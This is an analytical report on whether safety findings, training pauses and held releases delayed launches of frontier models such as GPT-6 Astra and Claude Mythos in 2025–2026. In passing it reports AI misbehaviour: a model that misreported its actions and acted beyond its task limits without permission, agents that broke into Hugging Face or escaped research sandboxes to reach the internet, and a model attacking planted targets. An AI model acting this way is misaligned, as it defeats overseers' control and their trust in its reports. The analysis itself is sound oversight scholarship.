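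However, OpenAI already tended to launch coding models in its own products first. GPT-5-Codex reached the API about a week after it reached Codex in September 2025, even though OpenAI hadn't rated it High for hacking. Some of the February gap would therefore probably have existed without new safeguards. If the usual gap was about a week, the safeguards account for roughly two weeks at most.

The gap could also understate the delay, because any safeguards OpenAI had to build before it could launch in Codex at all would have pushed back both dates equally.

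By November 2026, OpenAI had released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in Codex, the API and ChatGPT Work all on the same day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). These models were presumably better at hacking than GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI may have reused safeguards from earlier launches, which would fit the idea that building them for the first time caused the February delay. But it may also just have changed how it launches products.

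GPT-5.3-Codex therefore provides some evidence for a short delay to API access and none for a delay to the main launch.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. It reported that the model could find previously unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Anthropic gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

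Thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from public use altogether. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as a general precaution because it didn't know what the model might do, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger in mind. Thezvi believed Anthropic about the danger, partly because the company had persuaded some of the world's largest technology and security companies to cooperate, and a false claim would soon have backfired.

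In June, Anthropic released a newer model of the same class to the public with more safeguards. Dianne Penn, one of its product leaders, said the company was "deliberately more conservative" with this release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Dario Amodei gave a fuller account in October, when he defended Anthropic against claims that it was racing its rivals like any other company. He said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese account of his post, explains that Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February, but its cybersecurity safeguards were unfinished. Anthropic let a few partners use the model to strengthen their defences, then opened access to the public in June once the safeguards were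 ready. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting (quoted in the newsletter Tech Trenches).

Four months is probably an overestimate of the delay to a general release. Anthropic would have needed some time to prepare the product even if it had ignored the risks. The model it released in June, Claude Mythos 5, was also modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, so ordinary development must have taken up part of that time.

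Anthropic made Mythos available to its own staff on 24 February, according to a comment on a forum thread by joanv. It announced the limited release on 7 April and released the model generally on 9 June.

| If, without the safety work, Anthropic could have launched | Delay to general release |
|---|---|
| When its own staff began to use the model, on 24 February | 15 weeks |
| When Glasswing partners got access, on 7 April | 9 weeks |
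| Only when it had enough chips for the public | Anywhere from 0 to 15 weeks |

Nine weeks is better supported than 15, because by April outside companies were using the model for serious work. The forum comment also suggests that Anthropic spent about 24 hours checking the model's alignment before letting staff use it. If so, a very short review was enough for internal use, while the safeguards for public use took months.

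A shortage of chips is the main rival explanation. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that scarce computing power probably contributed to the limited release. Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing models. Three days before the announcement, it had stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with certain outside software that runs AI agents, and a manager said the company had to manage its capacity "thoughtfully". Claude's website had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days, an uptime of 98.73%.

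But a shortage doesn't explain whom Anthropic chose to serve. A company that only wanted to earn the most from scarce chips would have sold access to the highest bidders. Anthropic instead offered $100 million in credits to partners that would look for flaws in important software. R&D World counts this as sending capacity to valuable business customers, and the partners may well have become good customers later. Still, giving away computing power is an odd response to a shortage unless the partners' work matters for some other reason.

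Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI notes that they pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and whose launch hadn't led to a catastrophe. If they were right, the wait may have been unnecessary, but Anthropic still waited almost seven weeks after GPT-5.5's launch on 23 April to open its own model to the public. By then it had a good excuse to drop a costly precaution if it wanted one, although it would also have had to wait if it didn't have enough chips.

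Amodei had reason to present the wait as a sacrifice. He was answering critics, and Anthropic filed its public prospectus for a stock market listing within days of his post. Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of Anthropic's safety claims, notes that he described the sacrifice only months later. However, Anthropic had announced the limited release and the reason for it in April, so he didn't invent the explanation afterwards. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the February date or how much of a lead the company had.

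(The restriction wasn't watertight. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.)

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI never published a planned date for GPT-6 Astra, and Axios described the timing as unclear when the company announced on 7 August 2026 that the model might be rated Critical. But a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The official was probably repeating what OpenAI had said, so this isn't independent proof of a delay. It does show that OpenAI was describing one before it knew how the launch would go.

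| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Second half of July and August | After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI pauses certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | OpenAI stops any Astra work that doesn't yet meet its new security controls |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating and judges the safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | A limited set of organisations gets access |
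| Following days | Paying ChatGPT customers get access |

OpenAI had strong evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. With experts guiding the assessment, Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

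The repairs addressed both misuse of Astra and the model's own behaviour. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for cyberattacks and added monitors that can stop suspicious activity. To check the model's own behaviour, OpenAI gave it the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added an alignment test that staff had to wait for before they could use such models, according to its launch summary.

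Several of these tasks took time when OpenAI otherwise wanted to launch. The limited release came 27 days after the 7 August announcement. The delay from that finding was probably shorter, because OpenAI was still developing and testing Astra then and might not have been ready to launch for some time. The July pause in training could have added to the delay. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* attributes a delay of several weeks to the Hugging Face incident, while OpenAI stresses that Astra wasn't involved in the attack. These accounts are compatible, because OpenAI tightened its rules for all its strongest models after the incident.

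A government review could also explain the date. The Trump administration had drawn up a voluntary framework that could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A review that began around 7 August could have lasted almost until the launch. But companies had heard about the framework only that week, and basic questions were still open, including how long a review would take. Altman called the review "productive" but did not say whether OpenAI had waited for it. If it did, the review would still count as safety work as defined here, because officials were testing for dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI's own tests and repairs would explain less of the timing.

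The restricted rollout delayed access for some customers more than others. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got Astra first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says OpenAI wanted to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities before others could use the model. Glasswing's partners had nine weeks to do this, but Astra's first users had only days, so their head start can't have achieved much.

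The rollout doesn't look carefully planned either. Subscribers to ChatGPT's most expensive plan expected access on launch day and complained when they didn't get it. Altman apologised and said he hoped they could use Astra over the weekend, but he couldn't promise it. He may have been waiting for more chips, final safety checks or ordinary engineering work. Most of this delay lasted only days and affected only when subscribers got the model.

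OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for people defending computer systems. These were the same abilities that had earned the Critical rating, so the restriction followed directly from the safety finding. It is the clearest effect of safety work on this launch, although it limited what customers got and didn't set the main launch date.

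Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that Astra's delay may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model's development because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had already restricted the release of Mythos for the same reason, but OpenAI also slowed Astra's development.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version of Astra, GPT-6.1, in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On Monday 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the release, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). The Associated Press called this a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, published by Japan Today. Both descriptions are reasonable, because OpenAI dropped this version but meant to build later ones from the same base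 model.

OpenAI's testers found that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at reporting its actions truthfully and at staying within the limits of its task. It sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission and used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It had improved in other ways, including being less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a job is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles while still respecting limits. A more persistent model may have more chances to exceed those limits.

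To fix the problem, OpenAI planned to look for its cause and then use more reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on the tests that caught a problem might not fix the problem itself. If he is right, a quick repair could get the next version approved for release without making it much safer.

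OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. It would have launched GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 extra days for a better Astra, depending on the exact date. OpenAI may have needed that time to repair the model, or it may have planned GPT-6.2 for November all along. In the second case, the cancellation deprived customers of GPT-6.1 for those few weeks but didn't delay its successor.

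OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was better at finishing complex work, because of how it went about that work. That is at least some evidence that safety mattered beyond ordinary product quality. The best rival explanation, that Astra was simply a disappointing product, fits Altman's own account of the decision, but a developer that cared only about pleasing customers would also have valued the model's improvements.

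Publicity is a weaker rival explanation. The news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and a White House meeting of AI executives. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the Senate was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from launching new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI had good reasons to look careful that week, but it also had good reasons to want a new flagship, since Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the day the news came. Publicity could explain why OpenAI spoke so openly about the decision, but it doesn't explain the test results unless OpenAI misreported them.

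OpenAI described the cancellation as separate from its recent pause in training, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. A general pause could have delayed any model, but OpenAI cited specific faults in this one.

The significance of the cancellation also depends on how much it cost OpenAI. The company was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, and had released the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Soon after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, which customers who wanted something new could use instead.

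A customer who settled for GPT-6.1 Sol in place of the missing model stayed with OpenAI but paid a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price for the same amount of text. Sol cost $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 and $40, which OpenAI said was 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6 Astra must have cost $10 and $50.

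Sol could also be nearly as good as Astra for some work. In the next generation, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding benchmark. If the gap in the GPT-6.1 generation was similar, many programmers lost little when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers with harder projects still had GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up only an improvement to its flagship. A company can enforce a safety rule more easily when breaking it would bring in little extra money.

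On the other hand, the release of GPT-6.1 Sol that autumn makes some rival explanations less likely, because it shows that OpenAI was still willing and able to launch models. Unless Sol faced easier tests, its release also suggests that OpenAI was judging each model separately, and that GPT-6.1 Astra failed where Sol passed.

Outsiders can't check that judgement. Barez welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how OpenAI had made it. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, also thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI hasn't said how far below the bar the model scored, or whether it had set the bar before the tests.

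### How well the cases support a delay

The grades below depend on whether OpenAI or Anthropic had a launch plan before the finding, whether the finding explains what happened next, and how much of that something else could explain. The evidence that a finding delayed a launch can be strong even if the evidence for how much delay it caused is weak. The companies chose to announce or confirm the safety decision in each of these cases, so the cases don't show how often safety findings affect launches.

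| Case | Planned launch | Actual launch | Best rival explanation | Likely delay from safety work | Support for a counterfactual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Week of 14 July 2025, after a first plan for June | 5 August 2025 | Kimi K2 made the model look weak | Up to about three weeks | Fairly strong |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | None published for the API | 5 February 2026 in Codex, apparently later that month in the API | OpenAI usually launched coding models in Codex first | Up to about two weeks, for the API only | Weak |
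| Claude Mythos Preview | None published | Limited release on 7 April 2026; general release of a similar model on 9 June | Too few chips to serve the public | About nine weeks, less if chips were short | Strong for some delay, moderate for its length |
| GPT-6 Astra | None published | Limited release on 3 September 2026, then paying customers within days | Unfinished development, or a government review | Some days or weeks | Fairly strong for some delay, weak for its length |
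| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | Never; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | The model was a poor product | Between 17 and 47 days until the next Astra | Strong that the findings stopped the launch, moderate that safety was the reason |

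## Do the training pauses and held releases of late 2026 move launch dates?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, and Anthropic also held back the general release of some new models. Holding a finished model for six weeks delays its launch by six weeks, but starting training six weeks late might delay the launch by six weeks, by a few days, or not at all.

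### How much of a training delay reaches the launch

In the invented schedule, the final tests end in week 9, three weeks before the planned launch. If pretraining ends six weeks late, the tests end in week 15 and the model launches then, only three weeks late.

| Invented case | Launch | Delay to launch |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds the finished model for six weeks from week 12 | Week 18 | Six weeks |
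| Pretraining ends six weeks late, and everything else could have been ready by week 9 | Week 15 instead of week 9 | Six weeks |
| Pretraining ends six weeks late, with the original announcement date | Week 15 instead of week 12 | Three weeks |
| The same, but post-training takes five weeks instead of eight | Week 12 | None |

A company might recover three weeks in post-training because its researchers kept running small experiments during the wait and found better methods. It could also train the model less and release a weaker one on time.

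The loss can also exceed six weeks, for example if the delayed training run misses its turn on the chips and has to wait for another project to finish.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

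The pause affected some of the training for GPT-6 Astra, so it could have delayed the launch by up to two weeks. Engineers could build safeguards while training was paused, so those two weeks shouldn't be added to the time OpenAI spent on Astra's safeguards. Other launch preparations could also continue. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products and other research continued.

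OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August. Astra launched six days after that run restarted, and OpenAI says the larger runs it held back are for future versions of Astra. This hold therefore probably had little effect on Astra's launch. It could have delayed GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2, but OpenAI didn't specify which version the run was for. The company used part of the wait for smaller training runs and evaluations, to learn whether the large run would be safe to start.

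The September pause was broader. On 20 September an OpenAI research model got limited internet access through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped the model's training run. The company then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own systems to look for others.

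This pause could delay a launch in more ways than the August pause. It covered evaluation, so a model that had finished training might still have had to wait for its final safety tests. It also stopped staff from using the strongest models with tools, which presumably slowed their other work.

OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, 11 days after it began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape and reach the live internet, so the company had repairs to make before it resumed training.

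Outsiders didn't learn that training had resumed until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also describes a separate review, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

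The pause didn't stop OpenAI from launching finished models. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, is the model the pause is most likely to have delayed. If OpenAI was training or testing that model in late September, the pause could account for up to 11 of the 17 to 47 extra days that customers waited for a better Astra. Safety work would still have caused those days of delay, but through the pause rather than the faults in GPT-6.1.

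The model that got internet access lost much more than 11 days. OpenAI decided not to resume training it, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. According to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the company planned a new run with more alignment measures and tests. If OpenAI had meant to sell a version of this model, its launch could slip by however long it takes to repeat the work.

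### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, announced a narrower pause. For several weeks, the company had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Training could continue in the other environments, so this pause may have reduced some models' practice at risky tasks such as hacking without delaying the models.

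On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced larger measures in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In September he had called for the industry to slow down enough for safety to keep up. In the new essay he proposed laws to require this and listed what Anthropic had already done voluntarily.

| What Anthropic did | For how long | How it could affect launches |
|---|---|---|
| Put off pretraining its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Could delay that model's launch, probably in 2027 |
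| Held the general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Delays any model that is otherwise ready |
| Limited its own staff's use of one frontier model | While it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring and controls | Could slow work on later models |
| Kept each model that advances the frontier out of research on making future models more capable | 14 days after training | Could slow work on later models |

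Amodei said Anthropic delayed the training mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the delay was not a response to an incident. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

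Amodei said the six-week delay applies to pretraining a model that doesn't exist yet. He gave no length for the separate hold on releases, which ends when the classifiers are good enough. Some coverage conflated the two. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a single six-week delay to a model's public release.

The hold on releases is much better evidence than the training delay that safety work moves launch dates. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "pushing back some model launches" because it had found that its misuse classifiers weren't up to the standard that more capable models require. Anthropic has not said that the training delay moved any launches.

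### Which models is Anthropic holding?

Amodei didn't name the held models. Claude Fable 5.2 can't be one of them, because Anthropic released it to the public on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Claude Mythos 5.2 came out the same day, but only for vetted organisations. It could count as held because the public can't use it, but Anthropic offers Fable as the public counterpart to Mythos, so the company may never have planned to release Mythos 5.2 generally.

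The held models are more likely to be newer ones that Anthropic hasn't announced. Amodei's remark about "more capable models" suggests they are stronger than those already on sale. Axios had reported a week earlier that the company had such models but had struggled to make them safe enough to release.

Outsiders can't measure the delay without names or planned dates. They wouldn't necessarily have noticed a gap in Anthropic's launches by 30 November either. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out seven weeks apart, so three weeks without a new frontier model was not unusual. According to Freedom Bunker, Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". Scripps News reports that Anthropic kept updating its top models during the autumn.

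It is also unclear how close the held models were to launch. If one had finished post-training and Anthropic had the chips to serve it, each week of the hold delays its launch by a week. If it still needed a month of ordinary work, the first month of the hold does not delay the launch.

### What the share prospectus disclosed

Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay on 26 October in its S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wrote in the section on risks to investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". It also warned that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

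The two accounts are compatible on the length of the delay, since six weeks is more than a month, but they give different reasons for it. The prospectus, as Tech Trenches describes it, attributes the delay to protecting the weights from theft. Amodei's essay also cites the model's alignment.

This difference affects whether the delay counts as safety work. A developer indifferent to harm would still want to stop rivals from stealing its most valuable product, so better protection against theft is partly ordinary business. It also prevents harm, because a thief could use the model without any safeguards. Alignment work fits the definition of safety work better, but the essay doesn't show how much of the six weeks each kind of work needed.

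Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus before November, when pretraining was due to start. That weakens the accusation, from a critic quoted by Freedom Bunker, that the company missed its schedule by six weeks and then presented the failure as restraint. Anthropic could still have known in October that the run would be late for other reasons.

Freedom Bunker also reports that the prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases as essential to staying at the frontier. If so, Anthropic can keep launching improved versions of existing models while the next one is delayed. Customers might then see no gap, even if the next model arrives six weeks late.

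### Is the training delay real?

As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. A company could therefore describe an ordinary gap between training runs as a pause.

One commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and needed its people and chips for post-training. A new run might then have had to wait until January anyway, in which case the pause would not have delayed pretraining.

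The best reply to the sceptics is that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Tech Trenches is harsh about Anthropic but accepts for this reason that the company moved something. The prospectus also presented the delay as a drawback to potential investors, whom Anthropic had little reason to impress with restraint. Still, the legal risk mostly deters outright invention. If Anthropic had tentatively planned a November start that it was unlikely to meet, it could truthfully report a delay.

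Another commenter argues that somebody would expose a sham. Many employees must know whether Anthropic really planned to start in November, and by the time of the essay the company was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. But confidentiality agreements might keep employees quiet, and they might disagree in good faith about why a training run had moved.

Supporters also point to how much of its lead a developer could lose. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. But Anthropic would lose that much only if the launch slipped by the full six weeks, and Amodei has a reason to present the delay as substantial.

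Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors saw little cost, because they had known about the training delay for a month. Tech Trenches also notes that a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

Anthropic may have been forced to hold its releases. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways that aren't obvious. After a summer in which several companies' models had escaped their test environments, releasing a stronger model with weak misuse classifiers could have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and new regulation. Safety would still have delayed the launch, but outside pressure would be part of the reason, along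 with Anthropic's own rules.

Anthropic therefore probably moved the start of pretraining. It is less certain that safety was the main reason, and the effect on a launch is unknown because the model hasn't been trained yet.

### What the delay would cost

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

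The next model could launch six weeks late even if Lifland's estimate of two or three days is right. Researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods and then use them in the January run, so the model could be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. The pause would therefore delay long-run progress by much less than six weeks.

Anthropic's research also moves quickly. METR found that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, six weeks of research produces as much progress as 12 weeks did before. That makes a complete stop more expensive, but it also means that research during a partial stop can recover more of the lost ground. (METR's evidence is hard for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.)

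According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the 14-day wait applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait therefore doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from selling the new model during those two weeks. It affects the next model, whose developers have to work with older tools during that time.

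Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20% faster. With it, they could do 14 days of work in about 11.7 days ($14 / 1.2 \approx 11.7$), so waiting 14 days for it sets them back about 2.3 days. The next launch would slip by at most that much, and by less if research wasn't on its critical path. The delay grows as models take over more of the research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic's wait applied throughout the period in which AI automates AI research, it would delay full automation by a median of about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of every frontier developer would delay it by about two months.

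Anthropic's staff transfers may affect its next few launches more than the training pauses or held releases. It has already moved dozens of people from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring. The teams that lost people build and run the models Anthropic sells, so a shortage of engineers could delay a launch, even one unrelated to the training run that Anthropic postponed to January.

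## What evidence would show which phase set a launch date?

Safety work can delay a launch, but so can disappointing results, a shortage of chips or a rival's plans. Each cause tends to leave different evidence, some of which outsiders can already see and some of which exists only in a company's internal records.

### What other causes leave behind

Llama 4 Behemoth is the clearest case of a model that missed its launch date because it wasn't good enough. Meta announced it in April 2025 as the largest of its Llama 4 models. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had planned to release it in April, around a developer conference, then in June, and then in the autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve the model's abilities, and some staff doubted it was enough of an advance to release.

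A delay to improve a weak model leaves evidence such as poor benchmark results and further training runs. The date may also slip several times, because nobody knows how long it will take to find an improvement. Safety repairs can slip repeatedly for the same reason, so the best evidence of which caused a delay is the test results that staff had just before each change of date. The company's stated reason is less reliable, because a developer might rather cite safety than admit that its model is weak. Some observers suspected OpenAI of doing this with its open-weight model.

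A shortage of chips usually leads to a staged launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 to subscribers on its most expensive ChatGPT plan. Sam Altman wrote that the company had wanted to include the cheaper Plus plan but had run out of chips, and that it would add tens of thousands more the following week. Plus subscribers got the model in early March. The evidence of a shortage is that subscribers on the most expensive plan got access first and that the second release date was tied to new hardware.

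It is harder to tell whether a rival's launch set the date. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. One company may have chosen the day because of the other, or both may have been ready that week. If a company brings a launch forward to match a rival, the best evidence is the work it leaves unfinished. Both launches left some work unfinished. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6, and most developers couldn't yet use GPT-5.3-Codex through the API. But Anthropic may never have planned to wait for Apollo, and OpenAI often launched coding models in its own tool first.

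A planned event is easier to identify because its organiser has to announce the date in advance. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4, at its first developer conference on 6 November 2023, a date it had announced two months earlier. A model launched at such an event may have been ready for weeks, or its developers may have rushed to finish it. Records of late changes to the model or dropped tests would help show which happened.

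### Did the date move, and what finished last?

Most launches can be sorted by whether the planned date moved and whether safety approval was the last task to finish. The table below is an original rule of thumb, not an established method of delay analysis.

| | Safety approval finished last | Something else finished last |
|---|---|---|
| **The launch date moved later** | Safety work probably delayed the launch | Another phase probably delayed the launch |
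| **The launch date held** | The date squeezed the testing, or testers finished just in time | Safety work had slack |

Whether safety work finished last depends on when staff finished the tests and repairs behind the launch approval, and how soon afterwards the model launched. The approval date alone doesn't show this, because a company that requires approval before every launch will usually sign it near the end, whatever caused the wait. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards good enough on 1 September 2026 and launched the model on 3 September, so safety work finished last or close to it. But OpenAI never published a planned date, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table Astra belongs in.

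If the date holds and safety work finishes last, the testers may have run out of time or just used all the time they had. People often finish work shortly before it is due, so a test report from the day before launch doesn't prove that anyone rushed. Comparing the completed tests with a plan written before the work began would help show whether the testers finished everything or dropped a large part of it to meet the date. For GPT-4o, staff complaints suggest that the testers had too little time, although one member of the team said that a week was enough to complete the tests.

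When a model launches late and straight after safety approval, safety work can appear to have caused the delay even if the delay began with retraining. In the invented schedule, post-training ends in week 8, the final tests end in week 9, and the company plans to launch in week 12. Suppose that in week 10 the engineers decide the model is too weak at programming. They retrain it until week 13, and the testers then spend a week repeating the final tests on the new version. The model launches in week 14, two weeks late, straight after safety approval.

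Without any safety work, the model would have launched in week 13, so safety work delayed it by one week. Without the programming fix, it would have launched in week 12, so the fix delayed it by two weeks. These delays add up to three weeks, although the launch was only two weeks late, because both include the extra week of tests. That week was needed only because the company required tests and the engineers had produced a new version to test. The company could truthfully say that the finished model had waited for safety testing, and few readers would guess that the delay began with a programming problem.

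The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a safety repair ends in week 13, after the company has given its week 12 event to another product, and the next event is in week 15. The announcement is now the last task to finish, so a reader of the table would blame marketing. But the model would have launched in week 12 without the repair, so safety work caused all three weeks of delay.

An investigator can avoid both mistakes by finding out why the date changed each time. When a launch moves, the company has to tell its engineers, marketing staff and partners, and a message from that day is likely to give a reason. An explanation the company writes months later is weaker evidence, because it has had time to choose the reason that sounds best.

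A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic's pause in pretraining was just a natural gap between training runs. That theory and Anthropic's account both predict no pretraining between November and January, so the pause alone can't show which is right. A summer plan that already scheduled the run for January would support the commenter's theory, while an October message postponing the run from November for security reasons would support Anthropic's account.

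### Schedules and approval logs

A schedule written before testing began is the best evidence of what the company intended. It is most useful if it lists each task and what depends on it, because an investigator can then remove the safety work and recalculate the launch date. If the schedule gives only a launch date, it can show only whether the plan slipped.

Companies often revise their schedules, so the investigator also has to choose which version to measure the delay against. Suppose a company first plans to launch in week 10, moves to week 12 because its chips are late, and launches in week 13 after a safety repair. The launch is three weeks behind the first plan but one week behind the plan in force when testers found the fault. The one-week figure is the better estimate of the repair's effect. The choice of version would make a large difference for Behemoth, which had at least three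 target dates within a few months.

Some planned launch dates are also too optimistic. If a developer usually launches a month late for ordinary reasons, a model that launches a month late after a safety finding isn't unusually late. The investigator would need to compare planned and actual dates over several launches, including those with no safety finding.

Approval logs are better evidence of which phase finished last. They could record when reviewers received the test results, what they asked for and when they agreed to the launch. If everything else was ready, a request for stronger safeguards followed by three weeks of work and then approval would be strong evidence of a safety delay.

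An approval log may not record a delay caused by safety work. If managers hear informally that a model would fail its review, they can hold the model back until they have fixed it, and the log would then contain only one quick approval. The log also covers only safety work, so it can't show whether the chips needed for the launch arrived a week after that work ended.

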